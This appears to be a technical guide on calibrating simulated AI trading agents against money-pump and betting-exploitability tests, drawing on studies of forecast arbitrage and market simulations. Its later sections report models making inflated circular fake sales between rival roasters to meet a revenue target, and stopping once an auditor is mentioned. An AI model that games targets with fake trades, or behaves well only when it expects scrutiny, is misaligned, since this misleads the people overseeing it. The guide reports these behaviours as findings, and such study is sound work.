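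No fitting method makes up for a wrong rule. According to *Bayesian calibration of differentiable agent-based models* (2023), simulation-based methods can perform worse when the simulation is misspecified. Suppose the real agents are fixed types: 72.9% complete all ten laps and the rest complete none, for an average of 7.29 laps. A programmer who assumes independent acceptance can match that average by setting the chance of completing each lap to 94%. But then 94% of the simulated agents complete at least one lap, and only 55% complete all ten. The programmer should therefore match the share of agents that lose nothing and the share that lose everything, as well as the average.

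### Using betting data

Betting tests produce an arbitrage profit for each set of questions, and a simulation can use these profits to calculate how often exploiting an agent would be profitable. If the exploiter pays a fixed percentage of each stake in trading costs, the guaranteed profit per unit staked is the arbitrage profit minus that percentage. With a trading cost of 0.5%, an arbitrage profit of 1.1% leaves 0.6%, and one of 0.4% becomes a loss of 0.1%.

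Andrews and Sarkar report how often GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts exceeded three such thresholds:

| Trading cost, as a share of the stake | Stock-days with at least that much arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48 of 100 |
| 0.5% | 15 of 100 |
| 1% | 6 of 100 |

"Stake" here means what the contract would pay, not its price. For a contract that would pay $100, a cost of 0.5% of the stake is 50 cents, even if the contract's price is only $5.

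With a trading cost of 0.5%, an exploiter could profit on at most 15% of stock-days by betting at the stated probabilities. This is an upper bound because it assumes that the exploiter knows all 14 of the model's prices, that the prices stay the same until the trade, and that the model accepts every bet. Nobody offered the model a bet, so to get an exploitability rate, the programmer has to multiply the 15% by the share of the profitable sets of bets that the model accepts in full. If each set contains three bets and the model accepts each independently with probability 0.9, the rate is 15% × 72.9%, or about 11%. If nobody has measured acceptance, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 15%.

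The 15% bound applies only to these questions and to bets at the stated prices. A model could lose more often if it accepts bets that are unfair by its own probabilities or answers harder questions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probability of a one-day return two, five or ten years ahead, the average arbitrage profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times GPT-OSS-120B's average for the next day. A simulation of a market in long-dated contracts shouldn't use the 15% bound.

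### Matching the exploiter

An exploitability rate depends on the exploiter as well as the model, so the simulated exploiter should be about as capable as the one in the test. If it is stronger or weaker, the programmer has to adjust the rate.

#### Knowledge

The tester in a trade test already knows the model's cycle and roughly how much it will pay for each swap, which is why the earlier example gave a rate of 20% for an informed exploiter and only 4% for one who picked items at random. The programmer can give the simulated exploiter the same information or make it spend time and money finding it. The exploiter must not be able to read the agent's parameters from the program, because it would then never waste an offer on an immune agent, and no real exploiter can do that.

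#### Search power

Dragonevskiy defines classes of limited traders that can help with matching. A trader in class k can combine bets on at most k statements, and a logical rule it knows must link them. In class 2, it can bet on a statement and its negation, or on one statement that the model priced differently in two formats. Class 3 adds sets of three, such as two statements and their conjunction, or "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "A is taller than C". Each class includes the ones below it, so the best guaranteed profit never falls as k rises.

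Suppose the four specialists in Kotawala's example, whose probabilities added up to 2.50, had each given 0.625 to their own sector. A trader who can combine only two sectors sells a contract on each for a total of 1.25 and pays out at most 1, for a guaranteed profit of 0.25, or 0.125 per unit staked. A trader who can combine three makes 0.29 per unit, and one who can combine all four makes 0.375. The strongest trader can therefore exploit the same forecasts for three times as much per unit as the weakest.

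Search also takes more computation as k rises. A hundred statements form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. For any fixed k, the work grows as a polynomial in the number of statements, but checking whether a whole set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set. A simulated exploiter that always finds the best bets among thousands of linked events is therefore unrealistic. If the tester ran a linear program on 14 events, the simulated exploiter should do the same.

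Real exploiters may also misjudge which bets are safe. Dragonevskiy trained a small neural network to choose among four sets of bets that could guarantee a profit and four decoys that couldn't. The network received only the prices and surface features, such as whether a statement contained a negation. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine sets, up from about half at the start. A programmer could make a simulated exploiter similarly fallible by having it place a quarter of its stakes on bets with no guaranteed profit.

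A developer may protect a model against simple bets without protecting it against more complex ones. When Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against class 2 traders, the median profit from negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but the average profit from conjunctions, which the training didn't cover, stayed at about 0.07. A later version of the training also reduced the profit from chains of comparisons that it didn't cover. An agent that represents a patched model therefore needs a separate vulnerability setting for each class of bet.

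Vulnerability can also depend on the subject. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could be exploited for almost no profit on questions about capital cities, but for a median of 0.43 per unit staked on questions about mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths. If the simulated exploiter can choose the subject, the average over subjects will understate the profit it can make.

#### Number of attempts

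An exploiter that can try again in a fresh session will succeed more often than one with a single attempt. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the formula for attempts at problems of different difficulty:

> chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Here pᵢ is the chance of success in one attempt at scenario i. Extra attempts help less when the losses are concentrated in a few scenarios. If one attempt succeeds 20% of the time on average, ten attempts at a scenario succeed at least once 89% of the time when every scenario carries the same risk. Under the previous section's beta distribution with θ = 20% and d = 5, the formula simplifies to k/(k + 4), which gives 71% for ten attempts. The programmer can't convert a one-attempt rate to a ten-attempt rate without knowing how much the chance of success varies between scenarios.

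#### Number of exploiters

Most tests have one exploiter, but a simulated market may have many, and competition among them can protect the agent. If one exploiter charges 2 credits for a swap, a rival can offer the same swap for 1, and the fee falls until it barely covers the cost of trading. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove more generally that in an economy in competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that only reduces what they own, even if they have unusual preferences that a monopolist could exploit.

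Competition between exploiters gives agents only limited protection from money-pump losses. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version of the same work, adds that when trading is costly, such losses become plausible for agents that wrongly predict their own future behavior. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) models agents that ask one previous buyer of a lottery how it went, and buy if the answer is good. In the model, such agents can be exploited through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. AI agents that copy each other's successful trades might have a similar weakness. A programmer should therefore let exploiters compete on fees inside the simulation rather than assume that competition removes the losses.

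### Reasoning, context and tools as settings

A simulated agent should have settings for reasoning, context and tools, with separate parameters for each combination that a tester has measured. Adding up the separate effects of these settings can give badly wrong estimates, as the invented factorial experiment showed.

*Context* determines how long the agent remembers a lap. The program can keep a record of laps that starts empty in each conversation, and let the agent notice the loop only if the record contains a lap. Context can matter more than any other setting. In the worked example, an agent that may notice the loop loses 1.15 laps on average in one long conversation. If the exploiter instead attempts ten single laps, each in a new conversation with a fresh copy of the agent, an attempt succeeds 72.9% of the time and the expected total is 7.29 laps, the same as for fixed types.

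For betting, the program should draw new probabilities for the agent in each conversation but keep them consistent within it, to match the pattern Filbry and colleagues found. They also suggest giving AI systems an explicit record of their beliefs that persists across conversations. An agent with such a record should reuse its earlier probabilities in a new conversation, so that an exploiter cannot profit by asking twice.

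*Reasoning* may change how often the agent accepts an offer, how often it notices a loop, and how well it updates its beliefs. The programmer should fit these separately, since one may improve without the others. In a guessing game about animals, Filbry and colleagues compared each model's beliefs with those implied by its earlier judgments. The two diverged after a few questions when models didn't reason, but Gemma 4 (31B) with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. An agent that bets as evidence arrives should therefore make larger updating errors when reasoning is off, and perhaps also after many pieces of evidence.

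*Tools* should change only what they have been shown to affect. A ledger that the trading system maintains can carry the record of laps into a new conversation, but its effect depends on how often the agent consults it, which has to be measured. Without a test of whether Python helps a model resist a money pump, a programmer has no basis for making an agent with Python less vulnerable, except as one case in a sensitivity analysis.

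### When a measurement is missing

Most programmers will lack data on at least one of these parameters, and a single guess would hide that gap. It is better to run the simulation across a range of values and report which conclusions change. If there is no evidence about the chance of stopping after a lap, the range should run from 0 to 100%. Data from a similar model can suggest a most likely value, but shouldn't narrow the range much unless the two models have behaved alike on other trades.

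The programmer should vary the uncertain parameters together, because the effect of one can depend on another. This table shows the expected laps, out of ten, for different acceptance rates:

| Chance of accepting each offer | Independent acceptance | Fixed types | Noticing the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.05 | 5.12 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.58 | 7.29 | 1.15 |
| 99% | 8.50 | 9.70 | 1.88 |

Raising the acceptance rate from 80% to 99% multiplies the loss by about eight if the agent decides on each trade independently, but by less than three if the agent may notice the loop. Someone who tried different acceptance rates only with the second kind of agent would conclude that a precise estimate of the rate isn't very important.

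It often helps to work out the value at which a conclusion reverses. Suppose an exploiter spends 10 credits finding a suitable target and earns 6 per lap. Exploitation is profitable only if the agent completes more than 1.67 laps on average. With an acceptance rate of 90%, this happens if the agent's chance of stopping after a lap is below about 23%. The tester then only needs to find out whether that chance is above or below 23%, and an estimate of 50% with a wide margin of error might be enough.

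A sensitivity analysis should include the choice of rule. If the records fit two rules equally well, the programmer should run both and report the results separately. Averaging the 7.29 laps of fixed types with the 1.15 laps of agents that notice the loop gives 4.22, which neither rule produces.

### Whether to keep an agent that nobody can exploit

Many simulations use agents that maximize expected utility and therefore never complete a money-pump cycle. Harris's *Summary* traces the usual argument for modeling advanced AI this way to Omohundro (2008). The argument is that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what such maximizers will do.

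The first step is a prediction about developers and markets as much as about AI. A company whose trading agent keeps losing money to the same trick will probably fix the agent, but it may not notice small losses or tricks that nobody has tried yet. The second step is weaker, because an agent can also avoid exploitation by refusing every trade or by sticking to a plan. The third step doesn't help a programmer who doesn't know the agent's utility function.

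The measurements give the maximizer some support. Several of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested made perfectly transitive choices. Andrews cites Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that later generations of models departed less from rational choice, and Chandak and colleagues, who found that training a model to forecast real events also made its forecasts harder to exploit. But Andrews says the evidence that larger models have coherent preferences is contested, because Ajayi and colleagues still found substantial incoherence in stress tests.

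Some apparent coherence also comes from overconfidence. Dragonevskiy found that a trader could make almost no guaranteed profit from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model within a single question format, but that the model gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1. Such forecasts can be coherent and still lose heavily to a better-informed trader. Replacing this model with a maximizer that holds accurate beliefs would remove those losses too.

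On balance, zero vulnerability is a poor default but a useful limiting case. It sets the lower end of the range in a sensitivity analysis, and it can expose programming errors, since an agent that can't be pumped should never complete a money-pump cycle. However, Laibson and Yariv point out that the absence of Dutch books in a market doesn't show that its participants have standard preferences, so a simulation with no exploitation may still contain vulnerable agents whom competition protects.

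To measure how much vulnerability matters, the programmer should compare the calibrated agent with a copy that differs only in vulnerability. The copy can have a 100% chance of noticing the loop just before it completes the first lap. Using a full maximizer instead would also change the agent's prices and attitude to risk, so the comparison would mix several effects. Setting the chance of acceptance to zero would be even worse, because the agent would refuse good trades as well as bad ones.

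## Checking that the simulated agent loses as the real model does

A simulated agent can match the test records behind it and still lose far more or far less than the real model would. Four checks can catch this, each further from the original test than the one before:

| Check | Statistic to compare | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fitted data | Number of item sets in which the model always, sometimes or never loses | The total loss matches, but it comes from the wrong number of item sets |
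| Predict new item sets | Share of new sets whose losses fall in the predicted range | Far fewer sets fall in the range than expected |
| Predict longer sequences | Share of runs still trading after each lap | The two curves separate after the last lap in the fitted data |
| Predict losses in a market | Loss per run, and the acceptance rate for each kind of offer | The loss is wrong, or it is right but comes from different trades |

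An agent that fails an early check can pass a later one only by luck, so the order matters.

### Old records, new items and longer runs

For the first check, the programmer runs the simulated agent through the original test many times. In the invented records used earlier to calculate rates, the model accepted 46 of 84 offers and lost in 8 of 40 sequences. An agent that accepts each offer with probability 46/84 would lose in 6.6 sequences on average, which is close to the model's 8, but its losses would be distributed differently. The model lost in only three of the ten item sets, and in one of them it lost all four sequences. The agent would usually lose in about five sets, and fewer than 1% of simulations would contain a set with four losses. The agent therefore fails the check, and its acceptance rate needs to vary between item sets.

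A flexible enough rule will pass this check even if it is wrong, so the tester should next check the simulation's predictions against results the programmer hasn't used. The tester should hold back whole item sets, because sequences from the same set tend to end the same way. Suppose the loss rates follow the earlier beta distribution, with an average of 20% and d = 5, and the tester runs ten sequences on each of 40 new sets. The simulation then predicts no losses in about 11 sets and more than five losses in about three. With a single rate of 20% for every set, it predicts no losses in about four sets and more than five in almost none. Both versions predict 80 losses in total, so the tester can't use the total to tell which is right. If 12 sets have more than five losses, rather than about three, the rates vary more than the programmer assumed.

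The new sets should also use new wording. Andrews suggests fixing the formal choice first and then writing several descriptions of it.

To check longer sequences, the programmer can fit the agent to runs of one or two laps and then predict runs of ten. This needs few ten-lap runs. Out of 30 on different item sets, under the decision rules from the previous section, about 22 would finish with fixed types, about one with independent acceptance, and almost certainly none if the agent may notice the loop.

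Very long runs can also remove earlier events from the model's input. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulated coffee market, a model whose history nears its length limit writes a summary and continues from that. If the summary omits a lap, the model can no longer respond to it, so the chance of stopping could fall late in a run.

### A market with the real model in it

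For the last check, the tester runs the same market twice, once with the real model as a trader and once with the simulated agent in its place, keeping the exploiter, the other traders and the random events the same. Sugiura and colleagues use this kind of substitution to compare models. The model under evaluation runs one coffee roaster for 90 simulated days, while another model runs the rival roaster, two farms and two retailers.

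Each run cost about $124, and Sugiura and colleagues could afford only three per setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average, with a standard deviation of $3,541. With three runs, the 95% interval for the mean is about $7,000 to $25,000, so comparing average earnings couldn't rule out a simulated roaster that earned half as much. Individual offers provide more data. Sonnet made about 120 offers and accepted about 80 in each run, and the tester can compare those with the simulated agent's offers and replies, though offers from the same run aren't independent.

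Comparing offers also catches an agent that gets the right total in the wrong way. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded colored chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colors. The players were 216 people, copies of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and programmed agents that inferred the other players' values from their replies. In the game with three colors, people captured 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o captured 62%.

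People and models reached those similar totals differently. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, and other people often refused. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, up to five for one, and proposed trades that would leave them worse off more often than people did. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. The programmed agents asked for more than they gave, met frequent refusals, and still gained the most.

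A programmer who matched only the total could replace GPT-4o with a trader that behaves like a person, and would not notice the error as long as copies traded only with each other. The error would probably become visible once an aggressive trader joined. Qian and colleagues warn that such a trader could exploit the models' concessions, but they never mixed the groups, so the size of the loss is unknown.

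The bargaining results also show that the usual pump script, in which the exploiter makes every offer, misses losing trades that the model itself proposes. Suppose a model values green chips at 50 cents each and red chips at 30 cents each, and offers three green chips for two red ones. If the other trader accepts, the model gives up $1.50 for 60 cents. The market check should therefore let the model make proposals, and count losing proposals separately from losing acceptances.

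### From one market to another

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 markets of human traders with markets made up of copies of one language model. Each round, the shares they traded paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. After 30 rounds, each share was redeemed for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout.

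People paid 31.31 on average. The models' average prices ranged from 13.43 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 18.17 for Grok-2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o stayed close to 14. Grok-2's markets did form a bubble and crash, but a much smaller one than people's. Copies of a model also traded more like one another than people did. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the gap is large enough to make human data a poor basis for calibrating AI traders.

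A buyer who pays 31 for a share worth 14 may still profit by reselling it for 35. A loss is certain only in the last round, when a share returns at most 15 (the redemption value plus the higher dividend) while 15 in cash grows to 15.75. Anyone who pays 15 or more in that round is sure to lose, and only those purchases should be counted as certain losses in this market's trade log.

Henning and colleagues also ran three mixed markets, each with four copies of each of six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but a noticeable bubble formed in the third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which had priced the share best when trading only with their own copies, came third and fifth in earnings. The best and worst earners were only about 3% apart, so the ranking may be due to chance. But a programmer who had tested each model only against itself would have had little warning of the bubble.

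In the coffee market, the five models that Sugiura and colleagues compared ranked in the same order by income when a weaker model ran the other five firms, but the amounts they earned changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5's income over 30 days rose from $4,324 to $7,920, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's barely changed. A simulation has to reproduce these amounts as well as the ranking. The ranking also changed when the models ran a farm or a shop instead of a coffee roaster.

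The simulated agent may also stop matching the real model when the goods or stakes change. A model that pays 2 credits out of 100 for a faster translation tool may refuse to pay $2,000 out of $100,000 for a faster supplier. The tester should repeat a few cycles at the simulation's lowest and highest stakes before assuming that the rate applies in between.

### Assigned roles

The finding mentioned earlier, that specialist roles make budget choices less consistent, comes from Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*. Wen had OpenAI's o1-mini divide a budget of 100 points between two goods at varying prices, and assigned the role in the opening instructions. The results below use the critical cost efficiency index, where 1 means no contradictions:

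| Role | Efficiency index | Contradictions counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 99 |
| None, second run | 0.850 | 70 |
| Economist | 0.298 | 100 |
| Biotechnology expert | 0.127 | 88 |

Contradictions were common even without a role, so the roles seem to have made them larger rather than more frequent. The drop in the index is far bigger than the difference between the two runs without a role.

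An index of 0.127 is remarkably low, though. An agent would score about that if one good always cost eight times as much as the other and it always spent everything on the more expensive one. A biotechnology expert would have no obvious reason to do that, and a mistake in reading the model's answers could produce the same pattern. Wen also lists an index of 0.873 for an earlier study of GPT-3.5, whereas Andrews gives more than 0.997 for the same study, so only the comparisons among Wen's own runs seem usable. The result concerns the exploitability implied by the model's choices.

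Not every role has this effect. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* that GPT's choices stayed consistent when they assigned it an age or gender, but not when they reworded the choice. Playing a person can also affect a model differently from advising one. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), GPT-4 became less averse to losses when it played a teenager, but its attitudes shifted differently when it gave advice. A test of a model in its role therefore has to use the exact instructions for that role.

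### Exploiters that learn and models that suspect a test

An exploiter that learns during the simulation may find a flaw in the simulated agent's code instead of a weakness in the real model. The tester can check this by running the same exploiter against the real model. If it takes 40 credits per run from the simulated agent but only 5 from the real model, it has mostly learned to exploit the code. Training an exploiter against the real model and then running it against the simulated agent shows whether the simulated agent lacks a weakness that the real model has.

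Persistence alone can also change how a counterpart trades. Claude Sonnet 5.5 offered farms 15% less than their asking price on average, and the farms often refused. But they lowered their asking prices further than in any other model's runs, and Sonnet ended up paying about $4 per kilogram, while the other models paid $5 to $7. The farms still made a profit, so this wasn't a money pump, but a simulated farm with a fixed minimum price would not reproduce the price drop.

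A model that suspects a test may trade more carefully than it would at work. Sugiura and colleagues found that two copies of GPT-6 Astra made fake sales to each other in all three runs without any mention of an auditor, but made none when a single sentence about an external auditor was included. This shows that expecting scrutiny can change how models trade, though not that they recognize money-pump tests. To check for this effect, the tester can hide the same offers in an ordinary-looking job and compare the loss rates. If the simulated agents would face audits in reality, the test instructions should mention audits.

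A new model version needs a check even if its name stays the same. The tester can run 50 scenarios once on each version and look at those where the results differ. Suppose the old version loses in ten scenarios and the new one in four, with three in common. The versions then differ on eight scenarios, and the old one lost in seven of them. If both versions were equally likely to lose, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the fall from 20% to 8% would be weak evidence that the new version is less likely to lose.

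### Trading in circles without being pumped

Counting pumps by searching a trade log for goods that return to their owner could mistake the fake sales for pumps. Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, and that no other measure mattered. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster. In the runs where it also ran the rival, each roaster sold the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, although consumers never pay more than $30. Each reported $30,000 of revenue, and neither had to pay for 90 days.

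Whether these circular trades happened depended on the partner:

| Model running the rival roaster | Runs with inflated circular trades |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 |

The goods went round in a circle, but neither roaster took money from the other because the two debts cancelled out. The trades misled the people who set the target. GPT-6 Astra's first roaster finished with an average profit of $187. When the auditor sentence stopped the circular trades, the roaster sold real coffee below cost to raise revenue and lost $2,065.

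To tell the two apart, the tester should follow each circle until the goods are back where they started, then add up the cash and debts that changed hands:

| In the log | Money pump | Circular trade for revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Net payment between the traders | The agent loses and the exploiter gains | About zero |
| Prices | May be close to normal | Often far above normal |
| Who proposes it | The exploiter | Either trader |
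| Rerun without the revenue target | The loss should remain | The trades should stop |

Without a target, none of the models Sugiura and colleagues evaluated ever traded with the rival roaster. They counted a circular trade as inflated only if a price was more than 1.5 times what consumers would pay. That filter suits their purpose but would miss a money pump that charges small fees at ordinary prices.

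The coffee market also ignores sales between firms that trade in both directions when it calculates prices for valuing stock. A simulation can copy this rule to keep fake sales from distorting its prices. But it should still include those sales when counting losses, because a money pump is also a series of trades in both directions.

If one roaster sold its coffee for $1,000 per kilogram and bought the other's for $1,050, this circular trade would raise its revenue but lose it $1,500. The log should record that as a loss to the firm, but it isn't evidence of cyclic preferences, because the model was told to care about revenue and not money.

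### What to report

Anyone who reuses a rate needs to know what produced it. This template uses the invented records from earlier, with other details made up:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier from the provider, not just the product name |
| Date | November 3–7, 2026 |
| Role and instructions | Translation manager; full text attached |
| Reasoning setting | High |
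| Context rule | Whole conversation visible; new session for each sequence |
| Tools | None |
| Goods and stakes | Translation tools; fee of 2 credits from a balance of 100 |
| Exploiter | Fixed script that knows the cycle, announces nothing and stops at the first refusal or after two laps |
| Kind of evidence | Realised |
| Denominator | 40 sequences on ten item sets, found by searching 50 sets |
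| Rate and interval | 20%; 95% interval from 7% to 48%, based on an effective sample of 13 |
| Checks passed | Fitted data and new item sets; not yet tested beyond two laps or in a market |
| Measure again if | The version, role, reasoning setting, context rule or tools change; stakes or sequence lengths go beyond those tested; the exploiter can learn; or a check fails |

The entry should also name the harness, the program that passes commands between the model and the market. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $5,577 in the coffee market with one harness and $12,194 with another, although its earnings with the second varied widely between runs. More reasoning doesn't always improve results. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210 on average at its high setting and earned $4,164 at its low one, so a label such as "reasoning on" isn't specific enough.
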